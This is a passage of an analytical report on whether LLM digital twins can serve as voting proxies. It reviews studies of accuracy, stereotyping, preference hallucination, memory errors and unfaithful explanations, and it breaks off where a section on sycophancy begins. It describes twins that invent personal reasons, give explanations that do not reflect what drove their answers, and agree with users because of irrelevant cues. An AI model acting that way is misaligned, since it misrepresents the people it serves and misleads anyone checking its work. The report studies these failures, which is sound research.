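Suppose the city's average rating of the road charge is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Marta rates it 80 today. Her deviation is 30 points. If her ratings would average 75 over many occasions, 25 of those points are stable and 5 are noise, meaning whatever was particular to today. If she also rates most things about 5 points higher than other people do, 5 of the stable points are her person signal. The other 20 are her person-by-item signal, which is specific to the road charge.

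A voting proxy needs the person-by-item signal most. A twin with only Marta's person signal would lean slightly towards yes on every measure.

We cannot tell from one answer how much of a deviation is noise, so Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that about 2,000 people in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. If the noise in the two answers is unrelated, the two deviations share only the stable signal, and the correlation between them equals the stable signal's share of the variance.

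That share was 61.2 per cent, which leaves 38.8 per cent for noise. Of the 61.2 points, 54.8 were person-by-item signal and only 6.4 were person signal. People therefore differ on these questions mostly in question-specific ways that last at least four weeks, and their inconsistency can't explain a twin's failure to match those differences. But four weeks is a short test, and some of the differences that seem stable here could change during a long campaign.

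### Twins against the item mean

The item-mean baseline predicts that each person will give the average of the other participants' answers to the same question. It scored higher than the twins in all four datasets. On 133 questions from 18 of the 19 Columbia studies, it scored 76.9 and the twins scored 75.8. In Twin-2K-500, it scored 75.6 and the twins scored 72.7. It scored 1.3 points higher than the twins on the 2016 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and 1.9 points higher on held-out studies from a collection of 210 social science experiments.

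The Twin-2K-500 twins drew attention because their normalised accuracy was close to 90 per cent. Using the mean answer to each item as the prediction for everyone scores 92.6 per cent on the same measure.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the twin, because only the baseline uses other people's answers, which are available before a referendum only if somebody runs a poll. The twins also lose partly because they misjudge the average. In the Columbia studies, their mean answer to a question was typically 8.6 points away from the human mean on a scale from 0 to 100. Twins may therefore still be useful where no poll exists, but the result shows that a twin can score in the seventies with almost no information about its owner.

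To measure directly how much the twins captured about individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each item's human mean from both the twins' and the people's answers, then calculated how much of the variance in people's deviations the twins explained. The twins explained 4.4 per cent in the Columbia studies, 5.3 per cent in Twin-2K-500, 10.8 per cent in the election survey and 1.8 per cent in the experiments. The effect is small but real. When the researchers randomly reassigned the Columbia twins to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never rose above 0.04 per cent.

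This analysis did not include the Stanford twins, and the combined twins of Park and colleagues had easily beaten a similar baseline, the sample's most common answer. They used a newer model than any that Ahn and colleagues scored, and their records often came close to the test questions. The analysis therefore doesn't show that every twin merely reproduces the item mean, but anyone who offers a twin as a proxy should have to show that it does more than that.

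### How much of the question-specific signal survives

In Twin-2K-500, the twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins never received, recovered 88 per cent of the person signal and 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal. The earlier answers fall short of 100 per cent because they also contain noise.

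A longer record helped only slightly. With no information about the person, the Columbia twins recovered 0.2 points of person-by-item signal, measured as a share of the variance in deviations. Fourteen demographic answers raised this to 3.1 points, and hundreds of further answers raised it to 4.3. As with accuracy, changing the model did not help the twins predict deviations.

To test whether the model or the record was at fault, Ahn and colleagues compared the twins with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that learns how much weight to give each entry in the record. They trained it for each question on other participants' records and answers. It explained 9.0 per cent of the variance in deviations in the Columbia studies and 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the twins did. The regression had an advantage because it learned from answers to the same question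 it was predicting, but its success shows that the records hold information the twins did not use. In Twin-2K-500, it still explained only about a quarter of the 61.2 per cent of variance that is stable, so the records probably also lack much of the information needed to predict these deviations.

### Policy questions

The result most relevant to voting comes from a part of Twin-2K-500 where people rated their own support for ten policies on a five-point scale, then guessed what percentage of the public supported each one. The table gives percentage points of the variance in deviations within each set of questions.

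| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Guessed public support for the same policies | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The twin recovered roughly a quarter of the available signal on people's own policy support but almost none on the 29 other questions, although people's views on those were nearly as stable and as individual. The overall figure of a tenth therefore understates how much a twin can recover on questions that resemble ballot measures.

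The result is still modest. A predictor that explains 13.4 per cent of the variance has a correlation of about 0.37. If opinion were evenly split and followed a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would put people on the correct side about 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent for a month-old answer to the same question. The person signal would add several points to both figures.

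The result also seems to conflict with the finding of Peng and colleagues that twins' correlations were lower on political outcomes than on others. The two groups may have measured the same ability on different kinds of political question. The twins' records include party and ideology, which predict support for familiar, partisan policies well but are less useful for questions that don't divide the parties. One of the Columbia studies, for example, asked how people regard donors who give money to both parties.

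The election survey offers some support for this. Answers generated by GPT-3, a much older model, explained 21 per cent of the differences in people's ideology and 19 per cent in party identification, but 5 per cent in interest in politics and 0.05 per cent in patriotism. All four questions are political, but the model mainly distinguished people on the left from people on the right.

This explanation remains a conjecture because it rests on comparing only four survey questions with 12 political outcomes. The types of scale also differ, which Ahn and colleagues warn makes the sets of policy questions harder to compare. If the explanation is right, a proxy would be most reliable on the measures where a voter's party already predicts her vote. Ahn and colleagues did not check how much the twins add to a rule that uses only party and ideology.

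### Narrow answers and stereotypes

In the Columbia studies, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This under-dispersion means that the twins of people with unusual opinions tend to give more ordinary answers. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of the base model as a starting estimate of how anyone would answer, which the personal record shifts too little.

The full twins' answers were also closer to those of a twin built from demographics alone than to their owners' answers. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the full twins differed on average by 0.252 from their owners, 0.175 from the empty persona and 0.132 from the demographics-only twin. Peng and colleagues conclude that twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes.

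The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Answers from the same model to two prompts share the model's tendencies and lack people's day-to-day noise, so they would be fairly close even if one prompt made good use of a personal record. But the comparison is consistent with the small gain in accuracy from adding hundreds of answers to the demographics. Peng and colleagues connect these results to work by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who warned in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that models used in place of human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten them, presenting their members as more alike than they are. A proxy that flattened bakery owners would cast roughly the same vote for all of them.

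Personality tests show the same pull towards the middle. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them complete a 60-question Big Five questionnaire as each person. On openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 5, lower than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a population distribution. But the error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest openness, compared with 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the top quarter. Two smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without seeing any posts. The sample is small and the models are old, but a good average can hide such errors in newer systems too. An evaluation of voting proxies should therefore report results separately for people with unusual views.

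*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested newer models, most of them open, on 17 of the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. The twins' answers followed their own person's fairly well across questions. But on a single question, most correlations across people between the twins' answers and the humans' were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

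Zhang and Ma also tested whether the questions in a Big Five questionnaire work the same way for twins as for people. Researchers can add up someone's answers into a trait score partly because each question has a known relationship with the trait. If that relationship is equally strong in two groups, the test has what psychologists call metric invariance. None of the comparisons between people and twins met this standard, and more than half of the questions differed significantly, often because the twins' answers were more strongly related to the trait. For instance, the twin of an anxious person might give anxious answers throughout, while the real person worries about money but never about flying.

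### Unequal accuracy, default views and too much knowledge

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance. Gudiño and colleagues saw the same education gap in Brazil. The political gap is a particular problem for a voting proxy, which would misrepresent people at either end of the spectrum more often than those in the centre.

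When the Columbia twins differed from people, they often differed in a consistent direction. They were more likely than their owners to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, and more favourable to government regulation of fees. They also objected less to algorithms in hiring and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Peng and colleagues call these leanings "pro-human" and "pro-technology" and suggest that they come from the base model's training data, its later training on human feedback, or its standing instructions. A twin with these leanings could push its owner's vote on a tax or technology measure towards the model's default, even if nothing in her record supported that position.

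Twins also tend to be better informed and more calculating than the people they copy, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. On questions with objectively correct answers, the Columbia twins tended to show perfect knowledge. Zhang and Ma found that one model gave the correct number of African countries, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. They also used a scenario about refusing a vaccine, which psychologists use to study people's preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse, compared with between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the twins, depending on the model.

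Such knowledge is a defect in a delegate. A twin that corrects Marta's misreading of the road charge without telling her has become a trustee, and possibly nobody chose that role for it.

The twins were also slow to reflect changing circumstances. Zhang and Ma used survey data collected in waves during the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely changed how well they predicted people's answers. A twin voting after a scandal or a hard winter might therefore answer as if neither had happened.

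### What a richer record repairs

Park and colleagues compared demographic twins with combined twins on eight distortions that earlier researchers had reported. They had not preregistered this part of the study. The last column gives the share of the gap between the demographic twins and the participants that the combined twins closed.

| Measure | Demographic twins | Combined twins | People | Gap closed |
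|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Variance that one dimension explains | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
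| Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality in games for money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median is 53.5 per cent, so the richer record removed about half of the distortion. It had no measurable effect on hyper-rationality, and none of the other distortions disappeared.

The correlation between attitudes and ideology matters especially for voting. Real people's attitudes follow their ideology only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.26. The correlation was more than twice as strong in demographic twins, as though nearly all of them held a full set of liberal or conservative positions. It was still 0.38 in combined twins.

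Park and colleagues also repeated several of the Columbia tests. Demographic twins matched a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and their owners 61 per cent, while combined twins matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and their owners 73 per cent. In a separate test of stereotyping, twins built from a self-written paragraph leaned towards the demographic prediction by 15.6 points, while combined twins leaned towards the person by 3.6.

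The accuracy gaps between groups mostly shrank as well. The gap between the most and least accurately predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points for demographic twins to 5.2 for combined twins, and the gap between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7. Participants' own consistency on retest differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups and 3.5 between education groups, so the remaining gaps may largely reflect differences in how consistently each group answers. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

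Averaged across 92 questions related to ideology, neither kind of twin leaned noticeably left or right. This is compatible with the Columbia finding about taxes and regulation, because the models and questions were different and an average can hide errors that cancel out. The size of a distortion also depends on the model. GPT-4o's demographic twins showed little of the narrowing that appears with Opus 5.5.

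### Why a realistic spread can make individual predictions worse

Fine-tuning a model can reduce under-dispersion but also make the twins capture less of the individual. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. According to Ahn and colleagues, this increased the typical spread of the twins' answers in the Columbia studies from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal that the twins recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced this signal from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

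Some algebra explains how this can happen. Let r be the correlation between twins and people on one question, and let s be the spread of the twins' answers divided by the spread of the people's. If the twins get the average right, then

relative error = 1 + s² − 2rs

where relative error is the mean squared difference between twin and person, divided by the variance of people's answers. Giving everyone the item mean makes s zero and the relative error 1. With a correlation of 0.20, about what the Columbia twins achieved, a spread of 0.63 gives a relative error of 1.14 and a spread of 0.93 gives 1.49. The lowest possible error, 0.96, comes at a spread of just 0.20. Although the twins' answers varied too little to resemble a population, they varied too much for the amount the model knew about each person. This is also how a twin with some real information about its owner can lose to the item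 mean.

Adding variation unrelated to people's views also weakens the signal. If all the extra spread in the fine-tuned Columbia twins were of this kind, the recovered signal would fall from 4.3 points to about 4.3 × (0.63 ÷ 0.93)², or 2.0, which is close to the 1.7 that Ahn and colleagues found. The same rough calculation for Twin-2K-500 predicts a fall to only 3.7 points, so that model must also have lost information it previously used. Zhang and Ma saw a similar effect without any training. When they used a partly random procedure to adjust twins' answers to match the human distribution, the answers correlated less with those of individual people.

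The fine-tuned model at Stanford closed a median of 69.3 per cent of the distortion gaps and was the most accurate at predicting individuals. It probably did better because it trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was later tested on, so it could learn which parts of a record are relevant to each question. The same training closed 28 per cent of the gaps when the record contained only demographics.

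Models trained in this way may not do well on new questions, such as a new ballot measure. Ahn and colleagues examined one model that had been fine-tuned on 170 of the 210 social science experiments. It explained 7.6 per cent of people's deviations in those experiments but 0.7 per cent in the 40 it had not trained on, less than the 1.8 per cent explained by GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model without such training.

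### Illustration: a voter who crosses party lines

Ray, an invented voter, is a 61-year-old electrician in Arizona. He is a registered Republican, goes to church and calls himself conservative. He agrees with most Republicans on four of the six measures on his ballot: gun permits, school vouchers, property tax and voter identification. He disagrees with them on the other two, because he wants a higher minimum wage and legal cannabis.

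A rule that follows the party line would get four of Ray's six votes right, or 67 per cent. A twin built from his demographics would probably do the same. Its two errors would be on the measures where Ray votes least like other people with his profile.

Suppose Ray gives a two-hour interview and mentions that his daughter works full time in a warehouse and still can't pay her rent. A twin could infer that he supports a higher minimum wage, and would then get five votes right. Or the model might give more weight to the label "conservative" and vote no. The answers of even the best-informed Stanford twins correlated too strongly with ideology, which suggests this could happen. The interview contains nothing about cannabis, so the twin has to rely on his profile alone for that measure.

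If the twin votes no on both, Ray has spent two hours getting the same ballot his party registration would have predicted. Asking him about wages and cannabis would have taken less than a minute.

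## Hallucination: preferences the person never expressed

Ray's interview contained nothing about cannabis, but his twin voted on it. If the twin also reported that Ray opposes legal cannabis, that would be a preference hallucination. Such hallucinations can arise in several ways, and a check that catches one kind may miss another.

### Four ways to misreport one voter

In her record, Marta gave new local taxes a low rating and said nobody should pay extra for driving when no buses are running. She would probably vote yes on the road charge, but her proxy could misrepresent her in four ways.

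| Case | Vote | Reason the proxy gives | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference | No | Marta opposes the charge because she dislikes new local taxes | Her low rating of local taxes |
| Filled-in default | No | Marta opposes road charges, as shopkeepers do | Nothing about road charges |
| False memory | No | Marta said that nobody should pay to drive into the city | The same remark, limited to hours without buses |
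| Invented reason | Yes | Traffic keeps customers away from Marta's bakery | Nothing about traffic or customers |

Someone who compares the stated reasons with the record will catch the false memory and the invented reason fairly easily. The wrong inference is harder to catch because the tax rating is real, and the proxy mistakenly presents a conclusion drawn from it as Marta's known position. An accuracy score would not reveal the invented reason, since the vote is correct.

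Some inferences are much stronger than others. Park and colleagues list some of the answers that Opus 5.5 judged their interviews to imply. One participant said they vote in nearly every election, which is good evidence that they voted in 2016. The evidence for another participant's view on the death penalty was that they called themselves very liberal in almost all situations. That inference may well be right, but it relies on the link between ideology and attitudes that twins tend to exaggerate.

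When a model has no information about a person's preference, it usually gives a default answer. Park and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 without any information about the person 200 times, and it gave the same answer every time on 83 per cent of the survey questions. A short description of the person doesn't always change the default. The demographic twins gave the same answer about public spending on roads for all 1,052 participants. The combined twins relied on the default less, and when they departed from it, they matched the participants' own answers 67 per cent of the time.

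A model can also attach opinions to a label by default, without any reason. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) asked nine models to rate, as a man or as a woman, how harmful various claims might be to particular groups. Some claims were harmless controls, such as "A circle is round". Even on these controls, seven models gave significantly different average ratings when answering as a man than as a woman, though the gap was small for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

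The default also isn't necessarily what an average member of the public thinks. An average person's rating should fall between the average man's and the average woman's. Neumann and colleagues tested whether models' ratings followed this pattern on divisive topics. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met the standard of doing so on 80 per cent of claims. They studied groups, and several of their models are old, so the result doesn't show how often a personal twin would make such mistakes.

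### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the ones it has rarely seen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

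A voter's opinions are easier to guess than her birthday because they partly follow from other facts about her. But unless she is a public figure, the model's training text probably contains none of her opinions, so anything specific to her has to come from the record.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Most of the tests that developers use discourage this, because a right answer scores 1 while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how training on human ratings, which many developers use, also discourages expressions of uncertainty, because raters often prefer a confident answer to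 a hedged one.

The mathematical argument about scoring shows what the tests reward, but not how much of a particular model's guessing comes from them. It applies directly to the tests of twins, because scoring by exact agreement gives no credit to a twin that declines to answer. A developer who picks the twin with the highest score on such a test therefore has no reason to pick one that abstains. The prompt for Park and colleagues' earlier GPT-4o twins included the words "you must guess from one of the options presented".

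### When to vote, abstain or ask

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still scores 1 and an abstention 0, so

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), and 0.9 means 9 points.

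On a yes-or-no ballot, whether a proxy should ever abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong vote. If a wrong vote does as much harm as a right vote does good, the penalty is 1 and the threshold for voting is 0.5. The more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the proxy would never do better by abstaining. Abstention makes sense only if the owner thinks a vote against her wishes does more harm than a vote in line with them does good, as many people probably do.

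A proxy can also ask its owner, as Buterin proposes. Suppose that asking always produces the right vote but costs c points of the owner's attention. Asking is then worth 1 − c, and the proxy should vote without asking only if

p > 1 − c × (1 − t)

The table sets c at 0.2, so asking is worth 0.80. The middle columns give the expected score of voting without asking.

| Penalty for a wrong vote | 55% confident | 75% confident | 95% confident | Vote without asking above |
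|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 9 | −3.50 | −1.50 | 0.50 | 98% |

A proxy that is 55 or 75 per cent confident about the road charge should ask Marta, whatever the penalty for a wrong vote. At 95 per cent, it should vote without asking unless the penalty is 9 points. When c is below 1, asking is worth more than abstaining, so the proxy should abstain only if it can't reach her.

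The calculation treats any answer Marta gives as correct, which suits a delegate but not necessarily a trustee. Someone must also choose c and t, and two voters could reasonably choose very different values.

### Whether twins know when they don't know

These rules work only if the proxy's stated confidence is accurate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Park and colleagues found little sign of such overconfidence when they asked 200 participants' twins for the probability of each answer to the survey questions.

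They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an answer and what happened (1 if the person chose it, 0 if not). If a proxy gives a 70 per cent chance that Marta will vote yes and she does, the squared error is 0.09. If she votes no, it is 0.49. The Brier skill score then compares the twin with a simpler forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (twin's Brier score ÷ simpler forecast's Brier score)

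The simpler forecast gave everyone the same probabilities, equal to the share of the sample that chose each answer. A skill score of 0 means the twin did no better than this forecast, and 1 means it was always certain and always right.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample's answer shares | – | 0.057 | 0 |
| Demographic twin | 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.03 |
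| Interview twin | 0.0004 | 0.089 | 0.21 |
| Combined twin | 0.0014 | 0.102 | 0.28 |

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often those answers occurred. Even the largest figure, 0.0014, corresponds to a typical gap of only about four percentage points. Resolution measures how well a forecast separates likely answers from unlikely ones.

The demographic twins were the best calibrated, but their probabilities were hardly more informative than the sample's answer shares, so a proxy of that kind would have to ask its owner about most contested measures. The combined twins removed 28 per cent of the simpler forecast's error, which is a real improvement, especially since only that forecast used other people's answers to the same questions.

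The model could therefore express its uncertainty when asked for probabilities, but not when forced to choose a single answer. This is encouraging for the design of a proxy that asks the person when unsure, but the evidence comes from one model and one long-established survey. Calibration may be worse on a new local ballot measure, and a twin that is well calibrated on average can still be badly overconfident on a few questions.

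Running a twin twice is a poor way to check its confidence. In the same sample of 200, the combined twins repeated their answers 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the participants. Since the combined twins get about 27 per cent of answers wrong, most of their errors must reappear on the second run.

### False and outdated memories

Park and colleagues gave the model each participant's full transcript or survey answers. A proxy that serves someone for years would more likely depend on a memory system, software that extracts short notes from conversations, updates them and retrieves them. If a note is false, the proxy can be highly confident and wrong, even if it is well calibrated on accurate records.

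Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built *HaluMem*, a benchmark that tests each stage of this process separately. They created conversation histories between users and an AI assistant, covering 10 to 20 years of each user's life, marked about 15,000 facts that a memory system should store, and wrote about 3,500 questions to ask afterwards. Earlier benchmarks scored only the final answers, so researchers could not tell whether a system had stored the wrong fact, failed to update it or misused a correct one.

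In one example, a user describes becoming fascinated by parrots and reconsidering an earlier dislike of them, but the system records that the user dislikes parrots. In another, the assistant gets a friend's name wrong and the user corrects it, but the system stores the wrong name. In a third, a user mentions her promotion to Senior Researcher, but the system later gives her job title as Lead Research Scientist.

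Errors like these could also affect how a system records political views. It could shorten Marta's remark about buses to "opposes paying to drive", dropping the condition that decides her vote. If an assistant once told her that shopkeepers would lose money from a road charge, the system could store that as her opinion. It could also rely for years on a note made before she changed her mind.

Chen and colleagues find that existing memory systems tend to produce and accumulate errors when they extract and update notes, and that these errors carry over into the answers. Using a better language model to write the answers would not necessarily help, because it might still repeat a false note.

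Retrieval can go wrong even when every note is correct. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) examined false alarms, cases in which a system recalled something although the memory store did not hold the answer it needed. One person and two language models labelled a sample of these from stores of three sizes. Between 3 and 12 per cent of the recalled memories were helpful anyway. Memories that were on topic but useless made up 45 per cent in the smallest stores and 53 to 67 per cent in the larger ones.

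For a voting proxy, a memory on the right topic may be more dangerous than an unrelated one. If the search for Marta's view on the road charge returns an old complaint about parking fines, the model can quote a real complaint, so a wrong inference from it would look well supported.

Measuring hallucination in these systems also takes some care. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for healthcare assistants, defines the hallucination rate this way:

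hallucination rate = wrong answers given without a refusal ÷ all incorrect responses, including refusals

The hallucination rate is useful only alongside the number of wrong votes. A proxy that casts 10 wrong votes and never declines to vote has a rate of 100 per cent. One that casts 30 wrong votes and declines 10 times when it should have voted has a rate of 75 per cent, though it misrepresents its owner three times as often.

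Checking a proxy's answers may not reveal every bad memory. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) studied beliefs an AI agent had acquired that later became misleading, for example because circumstances changed. It measured how the model's internal states shifted in response to counterfactual questions. Scores for separating misleading beliefs from sound ones ranged from 76.2 to 96.7 per cent, where 50 is chance, and some misleading beliefs did not show in the agent's answers. The method needs access to the model's internal states, which the owner of a proxy built on a closed commercial model would not have.

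All of these results come from general or medical memory tasks, not from political preferences. Memory systems may lose more of what matters in an opinion than in a simple fact such as a job title, which has one current value. An opinion about a tax often comes with conditions, and a later remark may qualify an earlier one without replacing it. These benchmarks don't test whether opinions suffer more, or measure how often a memory error would change a vote. Losing the condition about buses would probably reverse Marta's vote, but a wrong job title might not affect it.

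### Whether the stated reason explains the vote

Explanations can make a proxy seem easier to supervise than it is, because an explanation can be accurate about Marta without being faithful, that is, without identifying what led the model to its answer. Marta does care about clean air, and a proxy might cite this even if the model voted yes because most people in its training text like buses.

Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. Before the model chose an answer, the prompt for the GPT-4o twins required it to write why the participant might pick each option, so it made a case even for the answers it then rejected. A convincing paragraph in favour of Marta's "yes" is therefore weak evidence that she would vote yes, since the same model could have written one for "no".

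Written reasoning also made almost no difference to accuracy in the newer twins. In a test on 64 participants, Opus 5.5 interview twins matched 72.3 per cent of answers when they first reasoned through the options in writing, and 72.4 per cent when they answered directly. A developer therefore cannot cite better accuracy as evidence that the written reasons contribute to the answers. This does not prove that the reasons were unfaithful, because the model may go through similar steps without writing them down.

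Many correct answers may have no personal reason that the twin could honestly cite. On political attitudes and votes, the interview twins were right 67 per cent of the time, although only 26 per cent of the answers were stated or implied in the transcripts. Even if the twins got all of those right, about 41 per cent of their answers were correct without clear support in the transcripts.

For most of these answers, an honest explanation would be something like "people with a similar background usually answer this way". Some may reflect many small cues in the interview, none convincing on its own. If the proxy gives a specific personal reason instead, it has probably invented that reason, even though the vote is correct, as in the last of Marta's four cases.

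A developer can test the proxy's stated reason for a vote by editing Marta's record. Suppose the proxy votes yes and cites her willingness to pay for better buses. If it still votes yes after the developer deletes that remark, the remark was not necessary, perhaps because her concern for clean air was enough on its own. A stronger test replaces the remark with a refusal to pay for buses. If the proxy votes yes again and now cites clean air, Marta has good reason to doubt the first explanation.

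The twin experiments described so far scored answers rather than reasons, so they don't show how often a voting proxy would fail such a test. For now, a proxy could show Marta the passages it retrieved and the probability it assigned to each answer. She could compare the passages with what she remembers saying, but she couldn't check whether a fluent paragraph about her motives matched what happened inside the model.

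## Sycophancy: answers that follow cues about the user

Marta might also find an explanation convincing because the model wrote what she seemed to want to hear. But a voting proxy is supposed to agree with its owner, so agreement alone isn't evidence of sycophancy.

Most researchers study sycophancy in assistants, which should sometimes disagree with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy broadly as unwarranted agreement and notes that researchers have measured it in very different ways. The measures include agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel, and support for the user's existing political views.

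A delegate is sycophantic when its answer follows something about the user or the conversation that isn't evidence of how the user would vote. If Marta misreads the charge's hours, an assistant that agrees with her is sycophantic, but a delegate that votes based on that misreading is faithful, because she would vote that way herself.

### The changed-cue test

With Marta's record held fixed, a researcher can change one cue that should not matter, such as any of these.

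| Cue | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The question mentions a "clean-air charge" | The question mentions a "tax on drivers" |
| Flattery | Marta asks without comment | Marta first praises the proxy's judgement |
| Identity label | The prompt calls her a liberal | The prompt calls her a conservative |
| Latest mood | She says she has had a good week | She says she has been lonely |

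If the vote changes, the proxy is following the cue. Because the same twin can answer differently on two runs, the researcher needs many runs of each version:

cue effect = share of yes votes with one version − share of yes votes with the other

Suppose the proxy votes yes in 80 of 100 runs when the question mentions a clean-air charge and in 50 of 100 when it mentions a tax on drivers. The cue effect is 0.30. Comparing two batches of runs with identical wording would show how much of that difference could be chance.

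A proxy that votes yes on everything would pass this test. Some models come close to doing so when given no persona. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), two of the larger models supported all but four of 47 proposals under that condition. The researcher should therefore also keep the cue fixed and reverse the record, for example by replacing Marta's willingness to pay for buses with a refusal. A faithful proxy's vote should then usually change.

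How much a cue should matter depends on what else the proxy knows. The label "conservative" is weak evidence about Marta's vote if the proxy has no record of her views, and it adds almost nothing once she has answered a question about road charges. If she says today that she opposes the charge, that is her stated position, and a delegate should normally follow it.

Wording is a harder case because it changes people's answers too. If the word "tax" on the official ballot would have turned Marta against the measure, a delegate meant to vote as she would have on the day should vote no. To test the twins fairly, the researcher therefore has to put both versions to people as well and check whether the twins' answers shift as much as people's do.

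### How training can produce the tendency

Developers commonly train chat models on human approval. People pick the better of two responses to the same message, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chat model to produce responses the second model scores highly. If people tend to pick responses that agree with them, this process rewards agreement. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that models tend to give the answer a user prefers, and found evidence that such training can strengthen the tendency. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then found sycophancy in all five assistants they studied.

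Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured how strong this human preference is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They took three public datasets of people's choices between responses and graded each response on a scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. In Anthropic's dataset, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

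Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. On false or unfounded claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. These results weaken the common explanation that people simply teach models to flatter them, but don't rule it out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on these choices, and a model could learn a general habit of agreeing from examples in which agreement was right.

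A developer can also have a language model score the responses, and the scoring rules may then reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rule for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to promote each of 20 values and, separately, its opposite. Models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the opposites. The rate was higher than for the opposite with all 20 values, and the gap grew as training went on. But the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, promoting the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.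 The experiment therefore shows that scoring rules can make a model more sycophantic, but not how much they contribute to sycophancy in commercial models.

The largest effect came from personalisation, which happens after training. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to draw unwarranted agreement with an invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points.

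The increase therefore came mainly from information that fitted the user, and a proxy's record consists of such information. In assistants, at least, a profile seems to increase sycophancy. Peng and colleagues describe the opposite hope among supporters of digital twins, that detailed personal data would counteract the underlying model's sycophancy.

### Two weeks of real conversations

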